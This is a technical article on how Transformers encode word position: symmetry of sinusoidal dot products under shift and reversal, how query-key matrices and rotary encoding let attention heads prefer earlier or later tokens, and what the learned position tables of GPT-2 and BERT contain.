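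Kiyono and colleagues then moved the first of the ten sentences to the end and scored its translation. They used sentences from the training data to rule out unfamiliar text as a cause of any drop in score. The ordinary model fell from 28.81 BLEU to 20.74, and the model with random shifts fell from 28.51 to 27.06. Moving a sentence also changes its neighbours, but this was true for both models, so most of the ordinary model's loss of 8 points probably comes from its reliance on absolute position. When all positions in an input moved by up to 500 places, the encoder's output vectors stayed almost identical in the model with random shifts, with cosine similarities close to 1.0, but not in the ordinary model.

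A Transformer with sinusoids can therefore become almost shift-invariant as a whole, words included, without any change to its architecture, but ordinary training on these long inputs did not make it so. This result is compatible with the regular attention that Wang and colleagues measured in their translation model, because their test covers only the first layer and averages over words. The mixed terms can still vary from word to word, and the values and residual connections carry absolute position into later layers.

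The practical disadvantage depends on the text. On single sentences of ordinary length, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 30.46 and 30.49 BLEU. When the test data included sentences longer than 50 tokens and the training data did not, the ordinary version scored 29.22 and the shifted one 29.80.

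## What symmetry under reversal means and when it matters

The dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors is the same for a token five places back as for one five places ahead. Yan and colleagues prove this as their second property of the encoding. For every position t and offset k,

p_t · p_(t−k) = p_t · p_(t+k)

and they conclude that the encoding is "unaware of the directionality". The equation is correct, but it concerns the bare position vectors, which a Transformer never compares directly. The conclusion needs further assumptions before it applies to a model.

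### Two symmetries in one equation

The proof has two steps:

1. The dot product depends only on the offset, so moving both positions back by k places doesn't change it: p_t · p_(t+k) = p_(t−k) · p_t.
2. A dot product doesn't depend on which vector comes first: p_(t−k) · p_t = p_t · p_(t−k).

In the width-8 example, p_2 · p_1 and p_2 · p_3 are both about 3.535.

The second step holds for any vectors. In GPT's table, for example, the dot product of rows 7 and 12 is the same in either order. This is exchange symmetry, meaning that position t scores position s exactly as s scores t. Wang and colleagues likewise say sinusoids are symmetric "because the dot product itself is symmetric", and they list this separately from shift invariance, which is the first step. Together, the two steps produce mirror symmetry, meaning that a token gives equal scores to the positions k steps before and k steps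 after it. Any position vectors with shift-invariant dot products have this property, so choosing different frequencies would not remove it. A table of random vectors lacks it only because its dot products are not shift-invariant, so the dot products of row 7 with rows 6 and 8 are unrelated.

Attention can distinguish the tokens before a position from those after it even when its scores are exchange-symmetric. Suppose the position vector of position t is the single number t. Positions t and s then score t × s, which is the same in either order. But the query at position 5 scores 20 with position 4 and 30 with position 6, so after the softmax the later token has e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of the earlier one. Every query likewise gives more weight to later tokens. This is possible because exchange symmetry only requires two positions to score the same when they swap the roles of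 query and key. It doesn't require one query to give the same score to the keys on either side of it.

A score can also be symmetric around each query but change when the query and key swap positions. If the score for a query at position t and a key at position s is −t × |t − s|, keys at equal distances on either side of the query get equal scores. But the score is −5 for a query at 5 and a key at 6, and −6 when they swap. The two symmetries coincide only when the score depends on the offset alone, because each then means that offsets k and −k get the same score. Sinusoidal dot products depend only on the offset, which makes the two symmetries easy to confuse.

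Exchange symmetry makes a preference for one side hard to maintain. An example of such a preference is a head that gives the token before the current one nine times the weight of the token after it, at every position.

1. The score of t with t − 1 must exceed its score with t + 1 by ln 9, or about 2.2.
2. By exchange symmetry, the score of t with t + 1 is also the score of t + 1 with t.
3. The score between neighbours therefore has to fall by at least 2.2 with each step along the sequence, which adds up to about 215 over 100 tokens.

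If the score can depend on the sign of the offset, a constant difference of 2.2 is enough everywhere.

In the four-part score for one sine-cosine pair, swapping t and s changes only the sign of b sin ω(t − s), so exchange symmetry requires only b = 0. Mirror symmetry also requires the two terms in t + s to vanish. A symmetric query-key matrix M can keep those terms, and the score can then come close to the t × s example. If M keeps only the sine of the slowest pair at width 8, the score is sin 0.001t × sin 0.001s, which is nearly proportional to t × s over the first few hundred positions. The score keeps increasing with key position until about position 1,570, where the pair has made a quarter turn.

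### Reversal as a reflection

Reversing a sequence of n tokens moves the token at position t to position n + 1 − t. Any two tokens stay the same distance apart, so the dot product of their position vectors doesn't change. At width 8, the position vectors of "dog" and "man" have a dot product of 2.564 both in "dog bites man" and in "man bites dog".

A single matrix carries out the whole reversal. Write N for n + 1. The formulas for the sine and cosine of a difference give, for each pair,

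1. sin ω(N − t) = −cos ωN · sin ωt + sin ωN · cos ωt
2. cos ω(N − t) = sin ωN · sin ωt + cos ωN · cos ωt

The multipliers don't depend on t. They form a 2×2 matrix with rows (−cos ωN, sin ωN) and (sin ωN, cos ωN), which reflects the pair's circle across a line through its centre. For three tokens, N is 4, and the matrix maps the first pair of position 1, (0.841, 0.540), to the first pair of position 3, (0.141, −0.990). Let F be the matrix that applies the corresponding reflection to each pair. F is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles, and applying it twice restores the original vectors.

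The entries of F depend on the sequence length N, so each length has its own F. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes the same relabelling for models with a causal mask. Reversing both the tokens and the mask leaves the predictions of a model with absolute position vectors unchanged, up to a fixed flip of the position index. For sinusoids, F performs this flip. A learned table generally has no orthogonal map that does so, because the dot product of its first two rows need not equal that of its last two.

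Reversing a text changes the position part of a head's score between two given words from p_tᵀ M p_s to p_tᵀ FᵀMF p_s. If M consists of blocks aI + bJ, the reflections in F leave every a unchanged and reverse the sign of every b, so the head gives the two words the same position score in both texts only if every b is zero.

### What it takes for an encoder to be blind to direction

Getting from the dot product to the behaviour of a whole network takes three premises:

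1. Positions affect attention scores only through distance. The score of two tokens depends on their content vectors and on |t − s|.
2. Positions do not enter the values or the residual connections, so the first layer receives plain word vectors.
3. There is no mask, so every token can attend to both sides.

An encoder that meets all three gives each word the same output in a sentence and in its reversal. The proof goes layer by layer:

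1. Before the first layer, "dog" has the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", and so do the other two words.
2. Suppose this is still true on entering some layer. Every pair of words is equally far apart in both sentences, so by premise 1 every pair has the same score.
3. By premise 3 each word attends to the same set of words, so the softmax produces the same weights.
4. By premise 2 the values are the same. Their weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, so the attention output is the same too.
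5. The residual connection, layer normalisation and feed-forward network treat each position separately with the same weights. Each word therefore leaves the layer with the same vector in both sentences, and step 2 applies to the next layer.

In the small example with "dog" at (1, 0), "bites" at (1, 1) and "man" at (0, 1), suppose the encoder subtracts the distance between two words from their score. In "dog bites man", the query at "dog" scores 1 with itself, 0 with "bites" and −2 with "man", and its output is (0.96, 0.29). The scores and output are the same in "man bites dog" because the distances are the same. In "dog man bites", the distances differ and the output is (0.89, 0.21). Such an encoder can distinguish many orders of the same words, but it can't distinguish an order from its reversal.

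ALiBi subtracts a multiple of the distance between two tokens from their attention score. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) gives this bias as −α|i − j|, which is the same for tokens equally far to the left and right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that ALiBi, unlike added position vectors, also keeps positions out of the values. ALiBi's designers intended it for GPT-type models, which have a causal mask. In an encoder with no mask and no other source of position, it would meet all three premises.

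Being unable to tell a sequence from its reverse would matter mainly where both orders are plausible. Most English sentences read backwards are not English, so an encoder trained on normal text could assume the usual word order and mostly be right. Yan and colleagues give examples where direction matters from their task of finding names. The words before "Inc." usually name an organisation, and the words after "in" are more likely than those before it to give a place or a time. An encoder given only distance cannot use "in" to tell its left neighbour from its right one. *Attention's Gravitational Field* (2026) argues similarly that offsets of +3 and −3 need separate coefficients in translation models and other bidirectional ones. An adjective before its noun often stands next to it, as in "a beautiful girl", while one after it usually has a verb in between, as in "the girl is beautiful".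 The paper reports performance gains from the separate coefficients.

### Where real Transformers escape the argument

The encoder of the original Transformer violates the first two premises. The position part of its score depends on a trained matrix M, and nothing in the architecture limits M to matrices that make this part depend only on distance. The mixed terms also depend on absolute positions. Vaswani and colleagues add the position vectors to the input, so the values and residual connections also contain position information.

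The proof fails if the second premise is false, even if attention ignores positions completely. Suppose every head gives every token equal weight. The feed-forward network still receives position information with each word, so it can compute a feature that is large only for "dog" in the first position. The next layer's averaging passes this feature to all the tokens, so the two sentences have different outputs. The network has to be nonlinear for this to work, because a plain average of the sums w_t + p_t is the same for both sentences, which have the same three words and the same three positions.

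None of the three premises holds for GPT, since it also has a causal mask. Dufter and colleagues describe a mixed case, the Shortformer, which adds position vectors to the queries and keys but not to the values.

| Model | Scores use distance only | No positions in values | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with ALiBi alone | yes | yes | yes |
| Original Transformer, encoder | no | no | yes |
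| Original Transformer, decoder | no | no | no |
| BERT | no | no | yes |
| Shortformer | no | yes | no |
| GPT and GPT-2 | no | no | no |

A "no" in the table means that the proof fails for that model. The trained model may or may not use direction. Elsewhere in their paper, Yan and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is "not easy" for a Transformer to distinguish the two sides. Their other objection, that a random M destroys the distance pattern, weakens the claim that the model cannot detect direction, because the dot product's mirror symmetry follows from its distance pattern and a random M destroys both.

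Their experiments give the weaker claim some support. They replaced the position vectors with a relative encoding whose sine terms change sign with the offset. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 89.57 to 91.33 on CoNLL2003, a standard test of finding names in English text, and from 46.38 to 58.17 on a small set of Chinese social-media posts. They had also removed the division by √d_k, but restoring it lowered these scores only to 91.06 and 57.40. But the new encoding supplies both distance and side, and the model also dropped the key matrix, so these results don't show that side alone produced the gain.

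### Models with shared queries and keys

Separate query and key matrices are not sufficient to give a Transformer a sense of direction, because without position vectors or a mask the permutation proof holds for every M, symmetric or not. They are not necessary either, because with position vectors a symmetric M can still favour one side, as in the t × s example. Some researchers nevertheless attribute a Transformer's sense of direction to these separate matrices. Mehta (2025) argues in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* that a symmetric operator cannot distinguish subject from object, as in "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river", and that the query-key split supplies the missing asymmetry. That argument is right for a table of how often words occur together, which contains no positions.

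Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, tested models that use one matrix W for both queries and keys. The score becomes z_t · z_s, where z_t = Wᵀx_t, so in every layer it is exchange-symmetric in words and positions together. To break the symmetry, they add a fixed sinusoidal encoding that gives m numbers for each pair of query position t and key position s. The model adds the score to each of these numbers and combines the m results linearly, using trained weights. This is equivalent to multiplying the score by a constant and adding a learned bias for each pair of positions, which breaks the symmetry because the bias can differ between (t, s) and (s, t).

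They first trained small encoders without masks on lists of 16, 64 or 128 digits. The tasks were to reverse the list, sort it, subtract each digit from 9, swap the two halves, and copy the list. The accuracies below are averages over many configurations, each trained for only two passes through the data.

| Task | Separate matrices | Shared | Shared, with added encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 0.529 | 0.475 | about 0.52 (implied by the average) |
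| Sort | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Subtract | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Swap | 0.524 | 0.471 | 0.530 |
| Copy | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.724 | 0.761 |

Sharing the matrices reduced performance by about 0.03 on average, and the added encoding recovered all of it. Kayyam and colleagues explain the losses on Reverse and Swap by saying that a symmetric attention map can't express direction, but the maps these two tasks require are themselves symmetric. To reverse a list of 16 digits, position 1 must attend to position 16, and position 16 to position 1. Swapping the halves pairs positions 1 and 9 in the same way.

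The score of each token with itself is a likelier obstacle. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) notes that shared matrices make this score a squared length, |z_t|², which cannot be negative. Two positions t and s cannot both score each other higher than themselves. If z_t · z_s exceeded both |z_t|² and |z_s|², then |z_t − z_s|² = |z_t|² + |z_s|² − 2 z_t · z_s would be negative. At least one partner in each pair must therefore attend to itself at least as much as to the other. This fits the X-shaped attention maps that Kayyam and colleagues show for shared matrices on these tasks, with one arm for the partner and one for the token itself. The added encoding both breaks the symmetry and changes self-scores, so its success doesn't show which problem it solved.

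Sharing matrices did no harm on image tasks, where the average was 0.766 with shared matrices, 0.758 with separate ones and 0.761 with the added encoding. Direction could hardly matter in some of these tasks, because CIFAR photographs were randomly flipped horizontally during training and another task used unordered sets of images.

In language models with 300 million parameters, sharing one matrix between queries and keys raised perplexity from 5.11 to 5.36, or 4.9%. Sharing one between keys and values saves the same number of parameters but raised perplexity by only 3.1%. Kayyam and colleagues attribute the 4.9% to a loss of directionality, but they also left the added encoding out of this test because the causal mask already makes attention asymmetric. The mask weakens their explanation. It lets only the later of two tokens attend to the other, so exchange symmetry equates a score the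 model uses with one it never uses. The increase more likely comes from the word part of the score and the constraint on each token's score with itself. With a shared matrix, for example, the word-word score of "dog" and "bites" is the same whichever of them is the query.

An encoder for ordinary text is a more relevant test because it has no mask. In *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models*, Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of BERT under the same conditions. Sharing the matrices lowered the average GLUE score from 78.74 to 74.82. The third version placed a small trained matrix S between the two shared projections, making the attention score z_tᵀ S z_s, and its GLUE average was 79.36. A lack of parameters doesn't explain the drop, because S adds only 0.6 million to the shared model's 102.4 million, which is still fewer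 than the unshared model's 109.5 million.

The largest loss was on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, where the score fell from 44.35 to 35.22 and then rose to 46.91 with S. This fits the explanation that the shared model has trouble with direction, since a task that depends on word order should then suffer most. Courtois and colleagues conclude that symmetry is undesirable in attention, but S also removes the constraint on self-scores. They did not test a symmetric S with some negative eigenvalues, which would remove that constraint without breaking exchange symmetry.

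Exact symmetry may be harmful even though approximate symmetry is common. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found that the query-key matrices of trained encoders are more symmetric than those of models with a causal mask. They also trained encoders whose M started symmetric but could change during training. On Wikipedia text, a 4-layer encoder with this start needed 73% fewer passes through the data to match the final loss of an ordinary one, and a 12-layer encoder needed 20% fewer. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but remained more symmetric than those with a random start. These measurements cover the whole matrix, including the part that deals with words, so they don't show how symmetric the position part is.

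## How a query-key matrix turns distance into direction

For scores to depend only on the offset, the query-key matrix M must consist of one 2×2 block aI + bJ for each frequency. In each block, a scales a part of the score that depends only on distance, and b scales a part whose sign depends on whether the other token comes before or after the current one. With suitable values of a and b, a head can give one particular offset the highest score, such as the previous token's. The dot product of two position vectors has b = 0 in every block, so it cannot favor the previous token over the next one.

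### The cosine part and the sine part

Take one pair with frequency ω. The identity matrix I leaves the key's pair as it is, so its share of the score is the familiar a cos ω(t − s). The matrix J, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), turns the key's pair (sin ωs, cos ωs) into (cos ωs, −sin ωs). The dot product with the query's pair is then

sin ωt · cos ωs − cos ωt · sin ωs = sin ω(t − s)

and the whole block gives the score

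a cos ω(t − s) + b sin ω(t − s).

The cosine is the same for offsets 5 and −5, so it doesn't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. The sine has the same size at both offsets but opposite signs. If b is positive, the sine part raises the scores of tokens shortly before the query, lowers those of tokens shortly after it, and adds nothing at the query's own position. This happens because J turns each key's pair into (cos ωs, −sin ωs), the value the pair would have a quarter of a wavelength later in the sequence. Shifting every key forward by that amount leaves nearby earlier keys closer to the query than nearby later ones.

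The sign of the sine distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones only within half a wavelength, which is 3.14 positions at frequency 1. At that frequency, the sine is positive for tokens one, two and three places back, but at four places back it is −0.757, and the negative sign wrongly indicates a later token. The sign is reliable up to 31 positions at frequency 0.1 and up to 3,141 at frequency 0.001.

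Lower frequencies distinguish direction over longer distances, but they separate neighbouring tokens less sharply. For the sine part alone to give the previous token nine times the weight of the next one, b has to be about 1.3 at frequency 1, 11 at frequency 0.1 and 1,100 at frequency 0.001.

Attending mostly to one side requires much less. Suppose a head has only the sine part, with frequency 0.1 and b = 2, and the query is the middle token of a 31-token sentence. The 15 earlier tokens together receive 92% of the attention, and the 15 later ones receive 7%.

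### Building a previous-token head

The sine part alone favours tokens a quarter of a wavelength back, which is about 16 positions at frequency 0.1. To aim at a nearer token, a head has to combine the two parts. Write a = r cos φ and b = r sin φ. The score of the block becomes

r cos(ω(t − s) − φ)

which is the old cosine with its peak moved from offset 0 to offset φ/ω. For the peak to fall on the previous token in every pair, φ must equal ω. With r = 1, this gives a = cos ω and b = sin ω, and the block is the rotation that moves a position vector forward by one step. If M consists of these blocks, it is the matrix R₁, and the score is

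p_tᵀ R₁ p_s = p_t · p_(s+1) = cos ω_0(t − s − 1) + cos ω_1(t − s − 1) + …

The head scores each key as if it were one position later, so the best match for position t is the key at t − 1.

At width 8, consider the query at "bites" in "dog bites man", and leave out the terms that involve words.

| | Previous ("dog") | Current ("bites") | Next ("man") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine part | 3.282 | 3.535 | 3.282 |
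| Sine part | 0.718 | 0.000 | −0.718 |
| Score | 4.000 | 3.535 | 2.564 |
| Attention weight | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Weight with scores × 10 | 0.990 | 0.0095 | 0.0000006 |

The cosine part is equal for the two neighbours and larger for the current token. The sine part accounts for the entire difference between "dog" and "man". Nearly all of it comes from the fastest pair, which contributes 0.708 of the 0.718.

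At its original scale, the head puts barely half of its attention on the previous token. Multiplying M by 10 multiplies every score by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, so when the lead of "dog" over "bites" grows from 0.465 to 4.65, the ratio of their weights grows from 1.6 to about 104. If the values are the word vectors from the earlier example, with "dog" at (1, 0), "bites" at (1, 1) and "man" at (0, 1), the output at "bites" is now (1.00, 0.01). In "man bites dog" it is (0.01, 1.00). The encoder has no mask here, so "bites" can attend to the words on both sides, and the outputs differ only because the head favors the word on the left.

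Having only four frequencies causes a problem in longer sentences. The dot product at distance 6 is 3.784, almost as large as at distance 0. The head shifts these high values one place back along with the main peak, so they fall on the tokens seven places back and five places ahead. With ten tokens on each side of the query and scores multiplied by 10, each of these two tokens receives 9% of the attention, and the previous token's weight falls to 79%. Multiplying the scores by 25 instead brings that weight back to 99%.

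Rotating by ℓ steps instead of one gives a head that attends ℓ places back, and rotating by −1 step gives a next-token head. The reverse rotation is the transpose of R₁, so exchanging the query and key matrices turns a previous-token head into a next-token head.

### Which frequencies a head can afford

A head of the original Transformer can't implement the full rotation R₁, because the rank of M limits a shift-invariant head to 32 of the 256 frequency pairs.

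For a previous-token head this is a mild restriction, if the head uses the right pairs. With all 256 pairs, the previous token's score would exceed its neighbours' by 6.9. The 32 fastest pairs alone give a lead of 6.2. Taking every eighth pair, which covers the whole range of wavelengths, gives a lead of only 1.1, and the 32 slowest pairs give a lead of less than a millionth. The model also divides scores by √64 = 8, which cuts the lead from 6.2 to 0.77. The head can make up for this with larger weights. With blocks six times the size of a plain rotation, the previous token gets about 103 times the attention weight of either neighbour.

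A head with a different function would use different pairs. For example, to favour every earlier token in a 50-token sentence, a head needs wavelengths above 100, which the fastest 32 pairs don't include. Each layer has eight heads, so it can contain both kinds.

### When word vectors occupy the same entries

All these numbers describe the position-position term. M also acts on the words, and there the rotation has an awkward side effect.

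In the head with the 32 fastest pairs, the position-position score is 32.0 for the previous token and 25.8 for the current one. But the word-word term also affects attention. At a typical start to training, the entries of the scaled word vectors are random with variance 1. For the current token, the word-word term compares the word's vector with a copy rotated by at most one radian in any pair. The two remain similar, so the term averages about 52. For two different words, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 8. The head would therefore attend overwhelmingly to the current token, or to another copy of the same word, instead of the previous token.

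Larger weights don't help, because they multiply the word terms by the same factor as the position terms. The head works only if the word vectors are small in the 64 entries it uses. Those entries make up an eighth of the model's width, and training can move the word information into other entries, for instance the slowest pairs.

### From a possible head to a trained one

*Reasoning by Superposition* uses the rotation as a building block in a proof about continuous chain of thought, in which a model feeds its output vector back in as the next input instead of first choosing a word. The paper proves that a two-layer Transformer working this way can find which of two nodes in a directed graph is reachable from a starting node. The input lists each edge as three tokens: the source, the target and a marker that ends the edge. The first layer has to copy the source and target into the marker's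 vector, so it needs one head that attends two places back and another that attends one place back. Mixing up the two positions would reverse the edge.

The construction puts the rotation into the key matrix:

1. The query at position t contains p_t.
2. The key at position s contains η R_ℓ p_s, which is η p_(s+ℓ), where η is an adjustable scale factor.
3. Their dot product is largest at s = t − ℓ, and a large η concentrates the attention there.

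The head should look back only from certain tokens, such as the edge marker. A second set of entries therefore adds a mixed term to the four-part score, one that depends on the current token and the key's position. For all other tokens, this mixed term outweighs the first term and sends attention to the start of the input.

The proof assumes away both difficulties above. Its queries have twice as many entries as the position vectors, so the rank limit has no effect. Words and positions occupy separate entries, so the rotation doesn't change the word entries.

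Such a proof shows that suitable matrices exist, but training may find different ones or none. The paper also reports on a two-layer GPT-2-style model trained on the graph task. In a representative attention map from its first layer, the edge markers put nearly all their attention on their own source and target tokens, as in the construction. Training therefore found the behaviour, but the map records only the resulting weights, so it doesn't show that the model's M contains rotations. A model with a causal mask doesn't strictly need the sine part for this either. A symmetric score with equal peaks one place before and one place after the query would work, because the mask removes the later peak.

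Other trained models have heads that behave similarly, including previous-token heads in GPT-2 and heads in translation models that attend to an adjacent token. GPT-2 learns its position vectors during training, so the sinusoidal construction does not directly apply to it.

### Rotary encoding builds the rotation in

With sinusoidal vectors, a head must learn a special form of M for its scores to depend only on the offset. With rotary encoding, every head's scores depend on position only through the offset, whatever the head's weights. Each head computes queries and keys from an input without position vectors and splits their coordinates into pairs. It then rotates each pair anticlockwise, by ωt for a query at position t and by ωs for a key at position s, and takes the dot product of the rotated query and key.

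Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, write out the result. A pair with query entries (q₁, q₂) and key entries (k₁, k₂) before the rotation contributes

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos ω(t − s) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin ω(t − s).

This is again the score of a block aI + bJ, with a = qᵀk and b = qᵀJk. The absolute positions have dropped out, and there are no mixed terms that would reintroduce them. But a and b now vary with the query and the key, and so in the first layer with the two words, instead of being fixed weights of the head.

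People sometimes assume that a score built from relative rotations must be blind to side. The sine term shows why it need not be. If α is the angle from the query to the key before the rotation, measured anticlockwise, the pair's score is

|q| |k| cos(ω(t − s) − α)

with its peak at offset α/ω. *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes the whole score in the same way, as a sum of waves with set frequencies whose heights and shifts depend on the query and key.

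Suppose the frequency is 1 and the query is (1, 0). If the key is also (1, 0), then α is 0, the sine term vanishes, and the key scores 0.540 both one place before the query and one place after it. If the key is instead (0.540, 0.841), which is (1, 0) rotated counterclockwise by one radian, it scores 1 one place before the query and −0.416 one place after it.

An unmasked encoder with rotary encoding and no other source of position can detect reversal only through this term. Its values contain no positions and it has no mask, so it meets two of the three conditions for being unable to detect reversal. The third fails only where a query and a key point in different directions. This can happen even when queries and keys share one matrix, because different words generally give vectors at different angles. With a shared matrix, however, two copies of the same word have α = 0 in the first layer,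 so a token gives its duplicate the same score on either side at the same distance.

Liu and colleagues argue that rotary encoding discards information. The formula above is the real part of a complex product, and the standard method drops the imaginary part, in which the sine is multiplied by qᵀk. They reverse the sign of the imaginary part and add it as a second group of heads. An ordinary rotary head can produce the same score by rotating its queries a quarter turn, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it can also distinguish keys on one side of the query from keys on the other. In their tests with models of 376 and 776 million parameters, the extended method did better on average than standard rotary encoding. They attribute the gain to better use of distant context, and they did not test direction.

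### Previous-token heads with rotary encoding

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that a rotary head can attend to the previous token as sharply as one likes. They give every position the same query, ψ, and the same key, ψ rotated forward by one step. The angle α then equals ω in every pair, and the score is the sum over pairs of cos ω(t − s − 1) times the pair's squared length in ψ. With the four frequencies of the width-8 example and a length of 1 for every pair of ψ, the scores are again 4.000, 3.535 and 2.564. A longer ψ sharpens the head, as a larger M did.

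The proof assumes identical queries, but a head computes its queries from words, so part of the input has to be the same for every word. For the rotary version of the proof, *Reasoning by Superposition* uses an input entry that always equals 1, and notes that a bias (a constant the model adds before attention) would also work. A component that all the word vectors share could also serve this purpose.

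Barbero and colleagues then looked for such heads in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google with 16 heads per layer and 128 frequency pairs per head. In the first layer, one head attends to the previous token and another to the current token, apparently regardless of the words. To see which frequencies the heads use, they measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations. In most heads, most of the length was in slow pairs. The two positional heads were unusual in using the fastest pairs, and Barbero and colleagues report that the model's construction is strikingly similar to the one in their proof.

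This is direct evidence that training produced a rotation of this kind in a large model, which the possibility proof for sinusoids does not provide. The result also agrees with the calculation for the original Transformer, in which the fastest pairs provide most of a previous-token head's precision. A rotary head with 64 entries has 32 frequencies, which are every eighth one of the original Transformer's 256. With equal lengths in all pairs, the previous token would lead by only 1.1, but a head can lengthen its fast pairs, as heads in Gemma do. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their findings about fast and slow frequencies carry over to sinusoidal encodings, but did not test this.

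The fastest pairs are useful for such heads but apparently not essential to the model. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma from scratch and measured their perplexity.

| Encoding | Wikipedia text | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary, all frequencies | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Without the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Without the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
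| No position encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter of the pairs left perplexity almost unchanged, while removing all position information clearly made it worse. The remaining pairs may be fast enough to pick out neighbouring tokens, and Gemma's causal mask already keeps later tokens out of attention. Perplexity averages over all kinds of text, so it could hide worse results on the few predictions that need the exact previous token.

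Because a and b depend on the query and key, a rotary head can also respond to a particular word at a particular offset. In another Gemma head that Barbero and colleagues describe, each token attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. Fast pairs seem to detect the apostrophe, and a band of slow pairs seems to produce the default attention to the start.

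The angle α affects both how well a key matches a query and the offset at which they match best. In the example with frequency 1, turning the key by another radian moves its best position from one place back to two places back. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* that this entanglement harms performance when a decision requires matching content and position separately. Their alternative, PoPE, removes the entanglement. In language models with 124 to 774 million parameters, PoPE gave lower perplexity than rotary encoding. It also did far better on a diagnostic task that requires finding an item by position alone or by content alone.

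With sinusoidal vectors, a and b in the position-position term are the same for all words, so a head that attends one place back does so from every token. The preferred offset can depend on the word only through the mixed terms or a later layer.

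## What the learned position vectors of GPT-2 and BERT contain

Sinusoidal position vectors rotate by the same angles at every step, but GPT-2 and BERT learn their position vectors, so any such regularity must come from training. After training, GPT-2's vectors change smoothly from one position to the next, while BERT's do so only partly.

### Reading positions out of the tables

In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) compared sinusoidal vectors with the learned position vectors of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained with much larger batches. For each set, they fitted a linear regression, which estimates a position from a weighted sum of its vector's entries. They used 512 positions and tested the regression on positions left out of the fit.

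Their second test used pairs of positions. They had wanted to predict the distance between the two, but this proved too hard for linear regression, so they trained a logistic classifier, which also relies on a weighted sum, to predict which position comes first.

| Position vectors | Average error in position | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
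| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128, and guessing the order at random would be wrong half the time. So even BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about position, and Wang and Chen go too far in concluding that the encoders' vectors "do not learn the information about the absolute positions".

A low error in the regression means that the vectors change smoothly enough for a rule fitted at some positions to work at others. The regression does not test whether a vector identifies its position. With 768 weights and only about 410 positions to fit, it could fit even a table of random vectors perfectly, but it would fail on the left-out positions, because row 300 of a random table is unrelated to rows 299 and 301. Sinusoids do so well because their slowest waves are almost straight lines over 512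 positions. At width 768, multiplying the sine of the slowest pair by 9,763 gives the position to within a quarter of a place.

### Why the second test can detect order

The dot product of two position vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot show which position comes first. The classifier receives the two vectors separately and applies different weights to each, so for positions t and s it can compute u · p_t + v · p_s. If u · p_t equals t and v = −u, this sum is t − s, and its sign gives the order. Any table of position vectors that allows a good linear estimate of position therefore also contains information about order.

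The slowest sine rises at every step over 512 positions, so comparing its values at two positions always gives the right order, and missing information cannot explain the sinusoids' 5.08% error rate. But the sine rises by only about 0.0001 per step, so the classifier needs very large weights to use it, and standard fitting methods tend to keep weights small. That is probably why GPT-2's vectors do better than the sinusoids on this test. The learned tables also contain more information about order than the classifier used. If the regression's errors were independent and roughly normal, comparing its position estimates would give the wrong order for about 9% of pairs with BERT's vectors and 0.3% with GPT-2's.

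In such a sum, the term u · p_t is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. Only v · p_s affects the attention weights, and it favours either later or earlier keys. GPT-2's first layer contains such a term.

### BERT's half-trained rows

In maps of the cosine similarity between BERT's position vectors, Wang and Chen found that nearby positions have similar vectors, but they found no clear pattern over longer distances and a visible break at position 128. BERT trained first on sequences of 128 tokens and then on sequences of 512 tokens, which made up only the last 10% of training according to Wennberg and Henter (2021) in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, the last 128 position vectors look almost completely untrained.

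Three quarters of the rows in the regression test were therefore updated during only a tenth of the training. The average error of 34 covers both these rows and the first 128, for which the error may be much lower.

BERT's table also spreads its variation over many more directions than GPT-2's or the sinusoids'. Wang and Chen suggest that the encoders' vectors hold information about more than position. But incomplete training could produce the same spread by leaving much of the rows' random starting values in place, so the spread is only weak evidence for their suggestion.

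### Shift invariance in ALBERT

Wennberg and Henter tested position tables for shift invariance, which means that the dot product of two rows depends only on the offset between them. They computed the dot product of every pair of rows in a table and arranged the results in a grid. Each diagonal of the grid is constant if the table is shift invariant. They measured how much of the grid's variance the best-fitting grid with constant diagonals could explain.

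In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose layers all use the same weights, this share was higher in the second release than in the first, which was trained less. The second release also had better average scores on language tasks. Shift invariance therefore seems to emerge during training, although the evidence comes from comparing released models instead of tracking one model as it trained. The evidence also does not show that shift invariance caused the better scores.

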